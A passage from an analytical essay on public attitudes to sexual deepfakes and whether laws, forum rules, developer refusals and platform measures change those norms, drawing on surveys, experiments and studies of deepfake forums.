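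The distinction that respondents draw between making and sharing depends on the image staying with its maker. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), a qualitative study, describes a woman who had used an app with her boyfriend to make playful videos of the two of them kissing. After they broke up and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband. The women in the study overwhelmingly rejected the idea that deepfakes are fun, largely because a private joke can later be used as a threat.

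### What has changed

These surveys don't show a clear trend because their questions differ. In 2023, 28 percent of people across the ten countries knew at least a little about deepfake pornography. By 2025, 67 percent of the British respondents had seen, or thought they might have seen, a deepfake of some kind. Familiarity has probably grown a lot, but condemnation was already strong in 2023, when the typical respondent in each of the ten countries strongly disagreed that people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a pornographic deepfake of them. That answer had little room to become stronger, and the British survey worded its question differently, so it can't show whether condemnation has weakened.

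Thorn does repeat some questions every year, and one shows a clear change. In 2019, 49 percent of American minors put all or most of the blame for a leaked nude photo on the person in it. By late 2025 only 35 percent did, according to Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), which surveyed 1,003 children aged 9 to 17. The question is about real pictures, and Thorn recruits from panels of volunteers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, the tendency to blame the person pictured, which directed disapproval at Hunter Moore's victims instead of his contributors, seems to be weakening among the young.

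### Jokes, politics and cloned voices

People are less united about deepfakes that are not sexual. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,403 British adults in which about 90 percent were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Their main worry was child sexual abuse, followed by distrust of information and the manipulation of public opinion, so the figure combines several fears. People can also worry about deepfakes without having a rule about which ones to condemn.

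The British police survey suggests that people have no general taboo against deepfakes. Almost one in six respondents, and a third of those aged 25 to 34, had made a humorous, political or sexual deepfake or said they would in future. Of the respondents who had seen deepfakes, 42 or 43 percent described them as humorous, and similar shares described them as scams or as political. Chinese users familiar with the technology told researchers that entertainment value makes a deepfake more acceptable, as do consent and openness.

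This is a problem for anyone who, like Habgood-Coote, wants "deepfake" to become a term of reproach. People can't easily use the word to condemn a faked nude if it also covers a friend's face on a dancing cat. The ten-country questions and the police scenarios were about sexual images, so their strong figures don't show how many people would object to a mocking clip of a minister or a cloned voice in a parody. The campaigns of 2026 suggest that many voters' reactions to such a clip would depend on the minister's party.

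### What people think others think

To test for a norm in Bicchieri's sense, a survey would need two answers from each person. It might ask whether making a faked nude of a classmate is wrong, and then how many of 100 people of the same age would say so. If 84 said it was wrong but the average guess was 50, many of them would be keeping quiet because they underestimated how many others agreed, and telling them the true figure might help them speak up. Most of the figures above cover only the private judgement.

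Thorn has asked young people about conduct. In 2023, 11 percent of minors thought that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10 percent preferred not to say. In late 2025, only 2 percent of teenagers admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Thorn suggests that young people may overestimate how often their peers do this.

But the two figures may be compatible. If 2 percent of pupils make such pictures and are spread randomly across classes, a class of 30 has about a 45 percent chance of including at least one of them. If one boy is known for it, his whole class could truthfully answer yes. So a gap of this kind isn't evidence that people misjudge each other.

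Thorn also asks minors whether it is normal for people their age to share real nudes with each other. Agreement fell from 27 percent in 2019 to 17 percent in 2025. Asking the same question about faked nudes every year would come closer to tracking a norm than asking about harm does.

When young people stay silent, or laugh along as in the sixth-form common room, their friends don't learn what they think. A 14-year-old boy told Thorn that he would block an offender instead of reporting him to the platform because anyone who reports is a snitch.

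The British police may have made misuse look more accepted than it is by leading their press release with the one in four survey respondents who saw nothing wrong or felt neutral. In the same survey, 92 percent called sexual deepfakes harmful, and leading with that figure would have given a young man who makes such images roughly the opposite impression.

### What people say and what they do

People who break a norm have a reason to hide it from pollsters. In Thorn's 2024 survey, only 24 people, or 2 percent, admitted making a deepfake nude. Thorn had recruited the minors through their parents or carers, which probably discouraged them from admitting it. The numbers are also too small to show who makes these images. Among teenagers, 2 percent of boys and 1 percent of girls admitted it in 2024, but a year later it was 1 percent of boys and 3 percent of girls.

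Counts of victims have a similar weakness, because people can't report fakes of themselves that they have never seen. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a study of several countries, almost a quarter of respondents reported some form of intimate image abuse, and digitally altered images were the least common form.

Answers about imagined situations don't reliably predict behaviour either. Norms and laws both need somebody to speak up, and fewer people do so than expect to. Of the young people in Thorn's 2024 survey who had never been a target, 62 percent said they would tell a parent or another trusted family member if someone made a deepfake nude of them, and 53 percent said they would go to the police. Of the 82 who had been targets, 34 percent had told a family member and 21 percent had gone to the police.

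Some of the people who told Thorn why they had made faked nudes mentioned curiosity, sexual pleasure or revenge on a bully. One 18-year-old woman did it because she "was dared to." Most young people may condemn faked nudes, but whoever dared her evidently didn't, and on that occasion a few friends' opinion influenced her more than the majority's.

The British survey suggests roughly how many people would make a sexual deepfake anyway. Of the 79 respondents who had made a deepfake, about 27 had made a sexual one of someone they knew. Another 182 had never made a deepfake but said they would, and 51 of them wanted to make a sexual one of someone they knew. The two groups total about 78 people out of 1,700, or one in 22. Even if half of them were joking or answering carelessly, an office of 200 would contain four or five. The police know of one creator who has posted more than 1,800 videos.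 The survey doesn't show whether conscience, fear of being caught or lack of opportunity had held back the 51 who had not yet made one.

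## Experiments on whether a law changes a norm

A new criminal law might deter the people in the British survey who wanted to make a sexual deepfake but had not yet done so. It might also change what they think is wrong, or what they think other people think is wrong, and so strengthen the norm. Since the 1990s, law professors have debated whether laws change norms this way, and economists and psychologists have later run experiments on it. Most of these experiments concern drinking, driving, marriage or parents' lateness, so their results don't apply directly to deepfakes.

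### How people learn from a law

Sunstein's idea that laws make statements doesn't by itself explain why anyone would change their mind. *Expressive law and social norms* (Nadler, 2024) summarises two explanations from Richard McAdams. First, laws help people coordinate. A driver who sees a Yield sign gives way even without police there, because she expects drivers on the other road to keep going. Second, people learn about each other from laws. Politicians mostly want to please voters, so when they ban something, people can infer that most voters disapprove of it. Nadler describes white people in the American South who privately doubted segregation in the mid-twentieth century but kept quiet because they thought the public strongly supported it. A law can correct a mistake like that, and the boys laughing along in the sixth-form common room are making a similar one.

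Citron (2009), in *Law's Expressive Value in Combating Cyber Gender Harassment*, applied the theory to online abuse of women. She thought law's condemnation of the abuse might matter more than its deterrent effect. Harassers were already posting doctored photographs of women being strangled, and she wrote that the public and the police dismissed such abuse as harmless teasing. She hoped law would teach people to see the harm, get women's complaints heard and eventually change the online subcultures that produced the abuse. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, extend the argument to people who make sexual deepfakes. They think people will come to see the practice as normal if it carries no criminal penalties.

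Such effects require people to notice the law. Nadler points out that most people don't know most criminal rules and assume that the law matches their own moral intuitions. Before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, most of the young Americans Thorn surveyed already believed it was illegal for a minor to fake a nude of an adult, so they can't have learned much on that point from the Act. People can also react against a law they see as an attack on their group. American gun sales, for instance, have jumped when buyers feared new restrictions.

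### One month either side of a birthday

It is hard to test whether a law changes a norm, because norms also change laws. Legislators who ban deepfakes have probably noticed that voters dislike them, so strong disapproval after a ban doesn't show that the ban caused it. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) avoids this problem by studying laws that set an arbitrary threshold. A British shopkeeper may sell alcohol to a customer aged 18 years and one month but not to one aged 17 years and 11 months. Without the law, hardly anyone would see a moral difference between the two sales, so if approval drops suddenly just below 18, the law must be the cause.

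The main experiment had 1,248 participants in Britain, drawn from one sample of students and two of the general population. Participants read short stories about people who knew the legal limit and stayed just inside it or went just over it. Each participant saw only one version of each story and rated the behaviour on a four-point scale from very appropriate to very inappropriate. In two of the samples, participants could win £30 if their rating matched the most common one, which gave them a reason to report the shared view instead of their own. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 to −1, so a move from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" is a fall of about 0.66.

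| Story | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in average rating, lowest and highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult has sex with a younger person | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Traveller doesn't declare cash | Just under the limit | 100 euros more than the limit allows | 0.86 to 0.97 |
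| Woman drives after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Woman drives on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

The effects are large, at least in the first three rows. Ratings fell just as sharply in the third sample, which guessed answers that other people had already given without being paid to agree. This is evidence against the worry that participants who wanted the £30 used legality as an easy way to agree with each other, whatever they thought the norm was. Arbitrary lines that had nothing to do with law produced no comparable falls. The published version, *Law and Norms* (2023), covers 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China. A follow-up with about 4,000 people, *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023), found the effect again, with little sign that it differed by gender or race.

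The weaker results for driving matter most for deepfakes. Lane and colleagues explain them with a model in which breaking a law reveals something about a person's character. In simplified form, the law adds this cost for anyone who goes over the line:

added cost = p × (K + L)

Here p is the chance of being caught, K is the punishment, and L is how far a person's standing falls with strangers who learn of the conviction. Someone who accepts that risk must care rather little about the harm, so even friends who hear what she did think worse of her. When the police are lenient, or people often break the rule by accident, breaking it reveals less about how much she cares, and approval falls less.

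On this model, anonymity weakens a law's effect on norms as well as its deterrent effect. When the chance of being caught is tiny, so is the expected penalty, as in the earlier deterrence example, and breaking the law then reveals almost nothing new about a person's character. This is only a prediction, and the researchers call their own evidence for the mechanism only suggestive. The fall was large for the age of consent, even though people usually have sex in private too. The stories also told participants exactly what the law was, whereas few people in the British police survey knew of the legislation on deepfakes.

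### A ruling and a lockdown

Before the US Supreme Court decided in 2015 whether same-sex couples could marry in every state, the psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck gave more than 1,600 people an article about the case, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. One version described a favourable ruling as likely and another as unlikely. People who read the first version thought Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, and became somewhat more supportive themselves.

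Tankard and Paluck also surveyed 1,063 people in five waves around the real ruling. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* reports that people perceived more public support for gay marriage after the ruling. Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that both liberals and conservatives perceived this increase, but that people's own attitudes did not change. Researchers describe the same pattern after other major rulings in a later Behavioral Scientist essay, *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* Because the ruling applied to the whole country, the survey had no comparison group, and the celebrations and news coverage could have caused some of the change. The earlier experiment does not have that problem, but it measured people's reactions to one article.

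Other researchers have found larger changes in private feeling. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes a study in which bias fell more sharply in states that had legalised same-sex marriage themselves. Perhaps people take more notice of their own legislators than of judges in Washington, or attitudes in those states may already have been changing faster.

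Changing perceived norms alone could be quite useful against sexual deepfakes. Most people already disapprove of them in private, and a law that only made this known might get some of those people to speak up. It would have less effect on the minority who see nothing wrong with them.

Researchers studied Covid-19 rules in a similar way. Lane and colleagues discuss one project in France and another in Britain that measured perceived norms as the rules changed. In Britain, Roberto Galbiati and colleagues surveyed people daily as the government brought in the 2020 lockdown, and found that people's idea of what others considered acceptable shifted sharply. Lane and colleagues caution that such laws often arrive together with other things that could move norms, such as intense media debate. In the spring of 2020, constant news of deaths could also have moved them. The lockdown was probably about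 as favourable a case as there could be for a law changing a norm, because almost everyone heard of the rule at once and could see whether their neighbours were obeying it. People learn about deepfake laws slowly, if at all, and can't see whether their neighbours are making deepfakes.

### The fine at the day-care centre

Some economists worry that penalties can weaken moral motives, an effect they call crowding out. The famous example comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998), a draft of the study, covers eleven private centres over 20 weeks. After four weeks, seven of them, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, for arriving ten or more minutes late.

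In the seven centres with a fine, late arrivals rose from an average of about 8 a week before the fine to 15 while it applied and 17 in the four weeks after the principals withdrew it, though one of the seven had no change. In the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8. econlife (2018) describes a version with ten centres, six of them with a fine, in which late arrivals more than doubled.

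*Is a Fine Still a Price?* summarises the popular explanation that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy, and parents who had felt guilty now felt they had paid. Gneezy and Rustichini emphasise what parents learned from the fine. The contract specified no penalty for lateness, so a parent might have feared something unpleasant, and then learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. They also accept that a very large fine might have kept every parent on time.

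Neither explanation applies easily to a criminal offence. A prison sentence and a criminal record don't feel like a fee, and few people would think that serving time made it acceptable to have faked nudes of a colleague. The danger is greater with small, fixed charges. X put a price on Grok's image tools when it limited them to paying subscribers, and a platform that owes a modest penalty for each image it fails to remove could treat the penalties as a running cost. Crowding out also requires a moral motive that the penalty can weaken. The parents knew the teachers and had to face them the next morning, so they probably felt some guilt. Many anonymous posters feel less, and the greater problem with them is that they are never penalized.

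Cancelling the fine in Haifa did not bring the old behaviour back during the last four weeks of the study, so legislators who try a weak penalty may not be able to undo the damage by repealing it.

### Laws that nobody reports breaking

*Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) presents a mathematical model of why some laws fail even when the penalties are severe.

1. Each person chooses how far to go in some activity, such as evading tax, and then deals with a partner whom chance assigns. She does worse the more her conduct differs from her partner's, and the worse people behave in general.
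2. A law sets a ceiling. If the authorities catch someone above it, that person pays a fine and has to come down to the ceiling.
3. The authorities rely partly on private people to report offenders. Someone who obeys the law has a reason to report a partner who doesn't, because the partner will then have to behave more as she does.
4. If the ceiling is far below what most people do, many people break the law. Offenders then mostly meet other offenders, who have little reason to report them. Everyone expects few reports, so still more people break the law.

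Tightening a law improves the behavior of people who obey it, but fewer people obey. Higher fines reduce the number of offenders, but the remaining offenders go further because they now match one another's behavior. A law that clashes badly with existing norms may backfire, while gradual tightening can change the norms too. In a summary of the research, Acemoglu and Jackson cite smoking bans, which began in places such as restaurants and cinemas and only later reached private offices. They also compare Greece, where people evaded 30 percent of taxes in 2011, with Britain, where the figure was 7 percent, and attribute part of the gap to Greeks not reporting each other.

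To apply this to deepfakes, suppose a boy shows a faked nude to five people at school, and each has a 20 percent chance of telling a teacher. The chance that at least one tells is about 67 percent. If he instead shows it to five people on a site for sexual deepfakes, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance falls to about 5 percent. The numbers are invented, but the difference is probably realistic. The model may overestimate reporting on such sites, because it pairs people at random, whereas someone who makes deepfakes can choose an audience that likes them. Reporting could be rare at school too, if many pupils agree with the 14-year-old who told Thorn that people who report are snitches.

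The model also suggests that a ban on watching sexual deepfakes might go too far to be effective. Bans on sharing them match what most people already think, but a ban on watching would be further from public opinion, since respondents in all ten countries of the YouGov survey objected least to watching. Few people would report a friend for it, so legislators might do better to begin with bans on making and sharing.

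### Voters who disapprove and stay loyal

The experiments on political fakes test informal punishment directly. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) ran three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

In the first study, 68 percent of 1,199 respondents said a campaign violates norms if it uses deepfakes to attack an opponent. But 48 percent said the same of a campaign that uses AI to allocate its resources, so part of the objection was probably to AI in general. In the second, 1,985 people read about one type of AI use or about none. Those who read about deception were more worried and more likely to see a violation, but they did not rate the parties lower.

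The third study had 4,451 participants, split roughly equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some read about the same conduct by Republicans, and a control group read nothing. People who read about their own side were more likely than the control group to see a violation, but they liked their party just as much. Independents didn't change their ratings of the parties either.

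This fits the campaigns of 2026, but it does not prove that campaigns lose nothing by using fakes. The participants read short descriptions, which are much less vivid than a faked video of a candidate. They also rated the party, and a voter can still like a party while refusing to vote for one of its candidates. In the earlier example of a hypothetical state, a deepfake stopped benefiting the campaign once about one in 45 of its supporters deserted. Each group of partisans in this study had about 500 people, so desertion at that rate would involve only about 11 of them and would hardly affect the average rating.

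Disapproval did affect what people wanted from government. In the second study, support for an immediate halt to powerful AI was 29 percent in the control group and 38 percent among those who had read about deception. In the third study, Democrats became more likely to want a halt whichever party had done the deceiving. People who will not punish their own side may still accept a rule that binds everyone, though the halt these respondents supported would apply to AI as a whole, not specifically to the campaigns that had misused it.

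### Warnings to people who are alone

Nobody seems to have run the most direct experiment, which would tell one random group that making a sexual deepfake is a crime, tell another group nothing, and compare what they do. The nearest thing is a test of Deepfakes/Real Harms, a free ten-minute lesson from University College Cork. According to *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026), the university's press release, the researchers tested the lesson on more than 2,000 people and measured its effects again weeks later. It weakened belief in several myths, including that a fake does harm only if viewers think it is real, and reduced people's stated intention to watch, share or make such images.

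The lesson in University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit* combines several messages, so its success can't show what law adds. It tells readers that most people think it is wrong to make these videos, then mentions a man in the United Kingdom who went to prison for using deepfake tools to make abuse images of children. It also asks readers to imagine the victim's side. Any of these elements could have changed their answers.

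Intentions also depend on who the target is. Scimex's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation* reports that participants in a survey of 213 heterosexual men in Australia said they would be more willing to make a sexual deepfake of a celebrity than of someone they knew. YouGov's respondents had condemned watching the two kinds almost equally. So people may apply the same moral rule to strangers and acquaintances but be more willing to break it with strangers, as one would expect if much of the restraint comes from having to meet the victim.

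An Australian experiment measured conduct instead of intentions. *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, from the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes a fake website that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. The 528 participants were aged 18 to 32. Of those who went straight to the landing page, 60 percent tried to enter. That fell to 43 percent among men who first saw a written warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal, and to 38 percent among men who saw the warning with an animation. The warning clearly reduced attempts to enter, but the further five-point drop with the animation could be chance, since each group had only about 176 men if the researchers divided them evenly.

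This is the best evidence that a reminder of the law can restrain a man who is alone at a screen. But the warning concerned images of minors, which carry a much heavier stigma than a faked picture of an adult. Some of the men may have wanted the pornography without meaning to upload anything. The message may also have worked by making them think that somebody was watching and that they were more likely to be caught. Around four in ten continued despite the warning.

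One reason to expect less from a law on its own may be that it reaches only people who have heard of it, while a warning reaches people as they are about to act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found that activity rose on other forums after the American law passed and a major site closed. Legislators can reach more people as they are about to act by requiring sites and search engines to show warnings. Search is a sensible place for them, since *Think Twice Before You Search* describes it as an under-studied route to sharing and making such images.

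The law may have a more reliable effect on victims, who can learn that it protects them without having to trace anyone. Citron and Penney report evidence that laws against cyber harassment help women to speak online when fear of abuse would otherwise keep many of them quiet. A girl who knows that a faked nude of her is a crime may be less likely to think she has to put up with it, and more likely to tell someone.

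## The rules of deepfake forums

Many people who make sexual deepfakes learn how in online groups whose other members approve. Ellickson's theory predicts that such a group's rules will protect its members rather than the women in the pictures. Several research teams have read these groups' posts, and most of their findings fit the prediction.

### From Reddit to a separate site

The Reddit community that gave deepfakes their name lasted about two months. Its members first made fakes of celebrities, but according to VICE's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI Assisted Porn*, some were soon sharing fakes of high-school girlfriends and other private people. Reddit banned the community in February 2018, when it had more than 90,000 users. Farokhmanesh (2018), in *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web*, considered the ban late because Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had already come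 out against such videos.

A site called MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the ban. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reports that its forum had about 725 posts a month in 2020 and 2021, less than a tenth of the number in the Reddit community's busiest month. So the ban broke up most of the conversation for several years, but the people who moved were more willing to pay. Reddit users had posted about seven requests a month for paid deepfakes, and the new site had 70 in August 2021. By November 2023 it held about 43,000 sexual deepfakes with more than 1.5 billion views in total, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025).

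Timmerman and colleagues think Reddit made a mistake by removing technical discussion along with the pornography, because people who wanted to learn face-swapping for film work then had to learn it on a pornographic site. That is plausible, but nobody knows how large the original community would have become if Reddit had left it alone.

### Celebrities only

MrDeepFakes, which closed in May 2025, allowed fakes only of celebrities, defined as people with more than 100,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, or 200,000 on TikTok. Han and colleagues looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 14 percent fell far below these thresholds. They could find no trace online of 29 of the 1,942. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders with little or no following. The 14 percent may be too high, because some targets could have deleted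 their accounts after finding the fakes, or too low, because the researchers didn't look up the people who appeared least often, who are probably less famous.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe a similar rule at another large forum that they do not name. Its deepfake section admits only pictures of adults who meet one of several criteria for fame. The researchers also read 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from a request board on 4chan, an anonymous message site with little moderation, and classed 86.1 percent as requests for sexual deepfakes. Posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals.

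Users of these sites may want different things, so it isn't clear that fame rules protect private people. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied a long-running thread on a different 4chan board, where requests for celebrities outnumbered requests for people the poster knew by about 30 to one. So people's habits differ a good deal even within one site.

A fame rule also tells members whom they may fake. Respondents in the ten-country YouGov survey hardly distinguished between famous people and others. MrDeepFakes also forbade members to show celebrities "in a negative manner," and gave rape, abuse and humiliation as examples. Whoever wrote the rule evidently thought that an ordinary pornographic fake did not show a woman in a negative manner. Han and colleagues found 1,017 videos by searching for themes like those the rule banned.

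Moderators were lax about requests too. The site required buyers to name a celebrity, but in a sample of 263 paid requests, 11 percent named nobody, and in eight of those the buyer said the target was not famous. One buyer wanted a deepfake of a girl they liked, and another wanted one of their own partner. Moderators left both requests up, approved sellers replied to both, and the second buyer later posted a glowing review. When somebody else asked for a deepfake of themselves, however, a moderator advised them to think about how far they trusted the seller, who could put the video on the public internet, a risk the other buyer's partner also faced.

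The site also banned deepfakes of children. Han and colleagues found one request that appeared to break this rule, and no moderator removed it. Nobody replied to it publicly, though about 95 percent of paid requests got a reply. Members may have taken the rule more seriously than the moderators did, or somebody may have answered in private.

### What members say about consent

Timmerman and colleagues read 148 threads from the site's general discussion section. Some members argued that it is wrong to make pornography of people who haven't agreed to it. Others replied that a video is not violence, or that people had been pasting faces onto bodies for decades. One said they would be "thrilled" to be deepfaked, though that person can consent only for themselves. The critics seem to have kept posting alongside the people they criticised. Their disapproval had little effect on the makers because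 it didn't change who could post, sell or get help.

Members agreed much more about deception. Everyone who discussed using deepfakes for fraud opposed it, some on moral grounds and some because they expected it to bring stricter laws. Members also advised one another to mark their videos as fake. In *Reading out of context*, from the site's early days, Popova likewise found small communities that labelled deepfakes and tried to keep them inside the group. This practice is close to the press photographers' rule and has the same gap. Popova's description also fits MrDeepFakes as it was then, with about 2,000 videos, better than the site it became.

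Deepfake makers cared about consent when the work was their own. Some complained that others copied and reposted their deepfakes, and claimed a right to profit from their own labour. Another member replied that the celebrity hadn't given permission either.

Forum members knew that outsiders disapproved. One warned anyone thinking of talking to journalists to hide their identity, because the subject always carried a stigma. When the researchers offered to pay makers for interviews, more than 250 people viewed the notice, but only one gave an interview. Shame seems to have made members secretive without stopping them.

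### What members do for each other

On MrDeepFakes, 81 percent of threads asking for technical help got a reply, typically within three and a half hours. Accounts less than 45 days old had started 39 percent of these threads, so Han and colleagues describe the site as welcoming to beginners. Sellers could apply for a trusted-seller badge. They had to show that they made their own videos and had no warnings from moderators, but the requirements the researchers list don't include evidence that the people in the videos had consented. One moderator, who also sold deepfakes, warned buyers against cheap offers and said another seller deserved a ban for doing bad work for a client.

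Ellickson would expect these norms, although the site was very different from Shasta County. It had about 611,000 registered profiles, and in the earlier data 93 percent of the people who posted on the forum had posted ten times or fewer. But 657 users had uploaded more than 95 percent of the videos. A few hundred people who kept the same screen names and bought, sold and moderated together for years could know one another's reputations fairly well.

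The 4chan thread is harder to explain, because more than 95 percent of its posts carry no name. Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from June to November 2025 and sorted them by what the poster was doing. Some posters share images, ask for them, or chat, while others, whom the researchers call educators, teach. Teaching accounts for only 1.3 percent of posts, but anonymous people do it even though it can't improve their reputation. They may like the response, since about two-thirds of posts that share a tool or guide get a reply, compared with 42 percent of requests for images.

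Helping is also easy, since it takes only a minute to point somebody to a guide. Making a picture for them takes longer, and members rarely do it. The researchers' software found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images were successful. That is probably an undercount, because the software misses some replies, but the gap is still very large. Sharing guides may be worse for the women concerned than sharing pictures, since a man who has learned the method can use it on anyone.

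Among users who posted under a name, 71 began making images during the study after starting in some other role, and 40 of them had previously exchanged posts with an educator. This doesn't prove that the teaching led them to start, because people who already mean to make images are the most likely to look for a teacher. In one exchange where nobody objected, a user asked how to make sexual images of people he knew. Another told him to use the same guide as for celebrities, and said he had already done it to every girl he knew.

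Medeiros and colleagues also studied six Reddit communities for sexual AI content, seven years after Reddit's ban. They found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned commercial undressing apps, one of which contained the word "consent". Two-thirds of the users who mentioned an app also posted a referral link, which can earn the poster free credits.

### Developers who refuse to help

Some of the people who write deepfake software have tried to enforce a stricter rule. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people involved in a free face-swapping program whose code anyone can copy and change. The project publicly opposes swapping faces without consent, and its leaders ban people who ask for help with pornography. One leader said the ban covers all pornography because he couldn't tell who had really consented and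 wasn't going to investigate.

The leaders think they can penalise people only by refusing to help them and banning them from the project's chat rooms. The program's licence lets anyone use it for any purpose, and the leaders believe they can't now change that. Some interviewees compared themselves to paint manufacturers, whom nobody blames for an offensive painting. Others said that deepfakes would have arrived without them. One leader sometimes saw from automatic crash reports that people were using the program for pornography. He ignored this because the reports helped him fix bugs.

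The developers seem sincere about consent, but they also had a reputation to protect. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub, the site that hosts its code, had put it behind a login page. One leader said the public statement was a response to this treatment. So the norm came partly from these gatekeepers, and the developers then enforced it themselves.

The rule probably stopped few people. MrDeepFakes members could use a rival program whose developer had no objection to pornography, and they could get quick answers from one another, so Han and colleagues conclude that refusing technical support doesn't work. A filter built into the software would be a stronger measure, but the leaders rejected one because they thought somebody would copy the code, remove the filter and attract everyone to a version with no ethical rules. One of the people interviewed disagreed,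 arguing that most people who want such images don't care how the program works and would give up. He may be right about most people, but one skilled person can remove the filter and let everyone else download the result. Han and colleagues found nine modified copies of another program that had a filter, and seven of them bypassed it.

Formal bans on such software can also lead people to disguise what they publish. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of sites where people share image models, suggests that some makers of sexual deepfake models leave the purpose out of their titles to satisfy the site's terms.

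### What members say about the law

MrDeepFakes members worried a good deal about the law before there was much law on deepfakes. Between 2018 and 2021 some asked whether they could be punished merely for watching, and many assumed a ban was coming. Others thought a ban would achieve little because the software was free and people were still improving it.

Users of the 4chan thread seemed fairly relaxed after the United States passed the Take It Down Act. In October 2025 one asked whether the authorities had arrested anybody for their posts, and another said no, adding that people were posting celebrity deepfakes every day. That was broadly true at the time, six months before the first conviction, but the answer is now out of date. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reports that the American authorities used the Act in June 2026 to seize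 the domain names of two deepfake sites.

Members also get the law wrong. A British user reassured others in August 2025 that sexual deepfakes of celebrities were still legal in the UK, though sharing them without consent had been a crime since the previous year. A forum can therefore weaken a law's expressive effect, because members learn about the law from people who don't want it to apply.

Medeiros and colleagues found that some experienced users responded to the American law by moving their more extreme images to private encrypted groups, which one user believed the law didn't technically cover. The researchers also note that the law doesn't apply to people who teach others to make deepfakes, advertise them or request them.

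One remark suggests that a law could work differently on the people who run such sites. In February 2024, members of MrDeepFakes asked the staff what a federal ban would mean. A staff member replied that it would let them do something else "without feeling bad about quitting" and take up creative hobbies they could show in public. This is only one person's remark, and it may have been a joke. But it describes someone who had kept working because of the group's norm of helping members, and who might have welcomed an excuse to leave.

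## Restraint by AI companies and hosting sites

Pornographers already had the code, so they could ignore the open-source developers who refused to help them. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers has much more control because it can refuse any request it receives. Millions of people use image generators but only a few companies make the best ones, so a norm might work among the makers even though it can't among the users. Japanese phone companies tried something similar about 25 years ago.

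### The shutter sound on Japanese phones

Soon after camera phones went on sale in Japan, some men began using them to photograph up women's skirts. The South China Morning Post's *#MeToo is too slow in Japan* reports that Kyocera relaunched an early model about a year later with a shutter sound that owners couldn't turn off. Tokyo Weekender traces the wider use of the sound to 2000, when police arrested the singer Masashi Tashiro for trying to take such a picture at a train station.

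No statute requires phones in Japan to make a camera shutter sound, though many people, including Tokyo Weekender's writer, think one does. A phone maker quoted in the same article said it followed the Japanese network operators' standards. PhotographyTalk's *Why All Cell Phones in Japan are Shipped With an Annoying Shutter* reports that the phone companies adopted the sound voluntarily and never published their rules. Operators sold most of the country's handsets, so a maker that left the sound out would have struggled to reach customers, and even Apple complied.

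The sound's effect is hard to measure because there were no silent phones for comparison. Japanese police recorded 1,741 cases of illicit photography in 2010, about 1.6 times as many as five years earlier, according to The Next Web's *Silent camera apps blamed for increased voyeurism in Japan* (2011). Engadget's *Japan's noisy iPhone problem* (2016) cites Tokyo figures from around 2013 that show a 60 percent rise since 2007, with phones used in 64 percent of cases. Far more people owned cameras by then, so the sound may still have deterred some men. It may even have added to the count by alerting victims who would not otherwise have noticed. But anyone could install an app that took pictures silently, and the developers of those apps had made no commitment to the operators.

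Until 2023 Japan had no national offence of covert sexual photography. Each prefecture punished it under its own nuisance ordinance, with different penalties and covering different places. When a flight attendant was photographed, police might not be able to establish which prefecture the plane had been flying over. Police made more than 5,000 arrests for covert photography in 2021, about three times the 2010 figure. In June 2023 parliament made it a national crime, with up to three years in prison, and also banned passing the pictures on. The shutter sound could warn a victim, but police still needed a law to charge the photographer.

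### What AI companies refused by 2025

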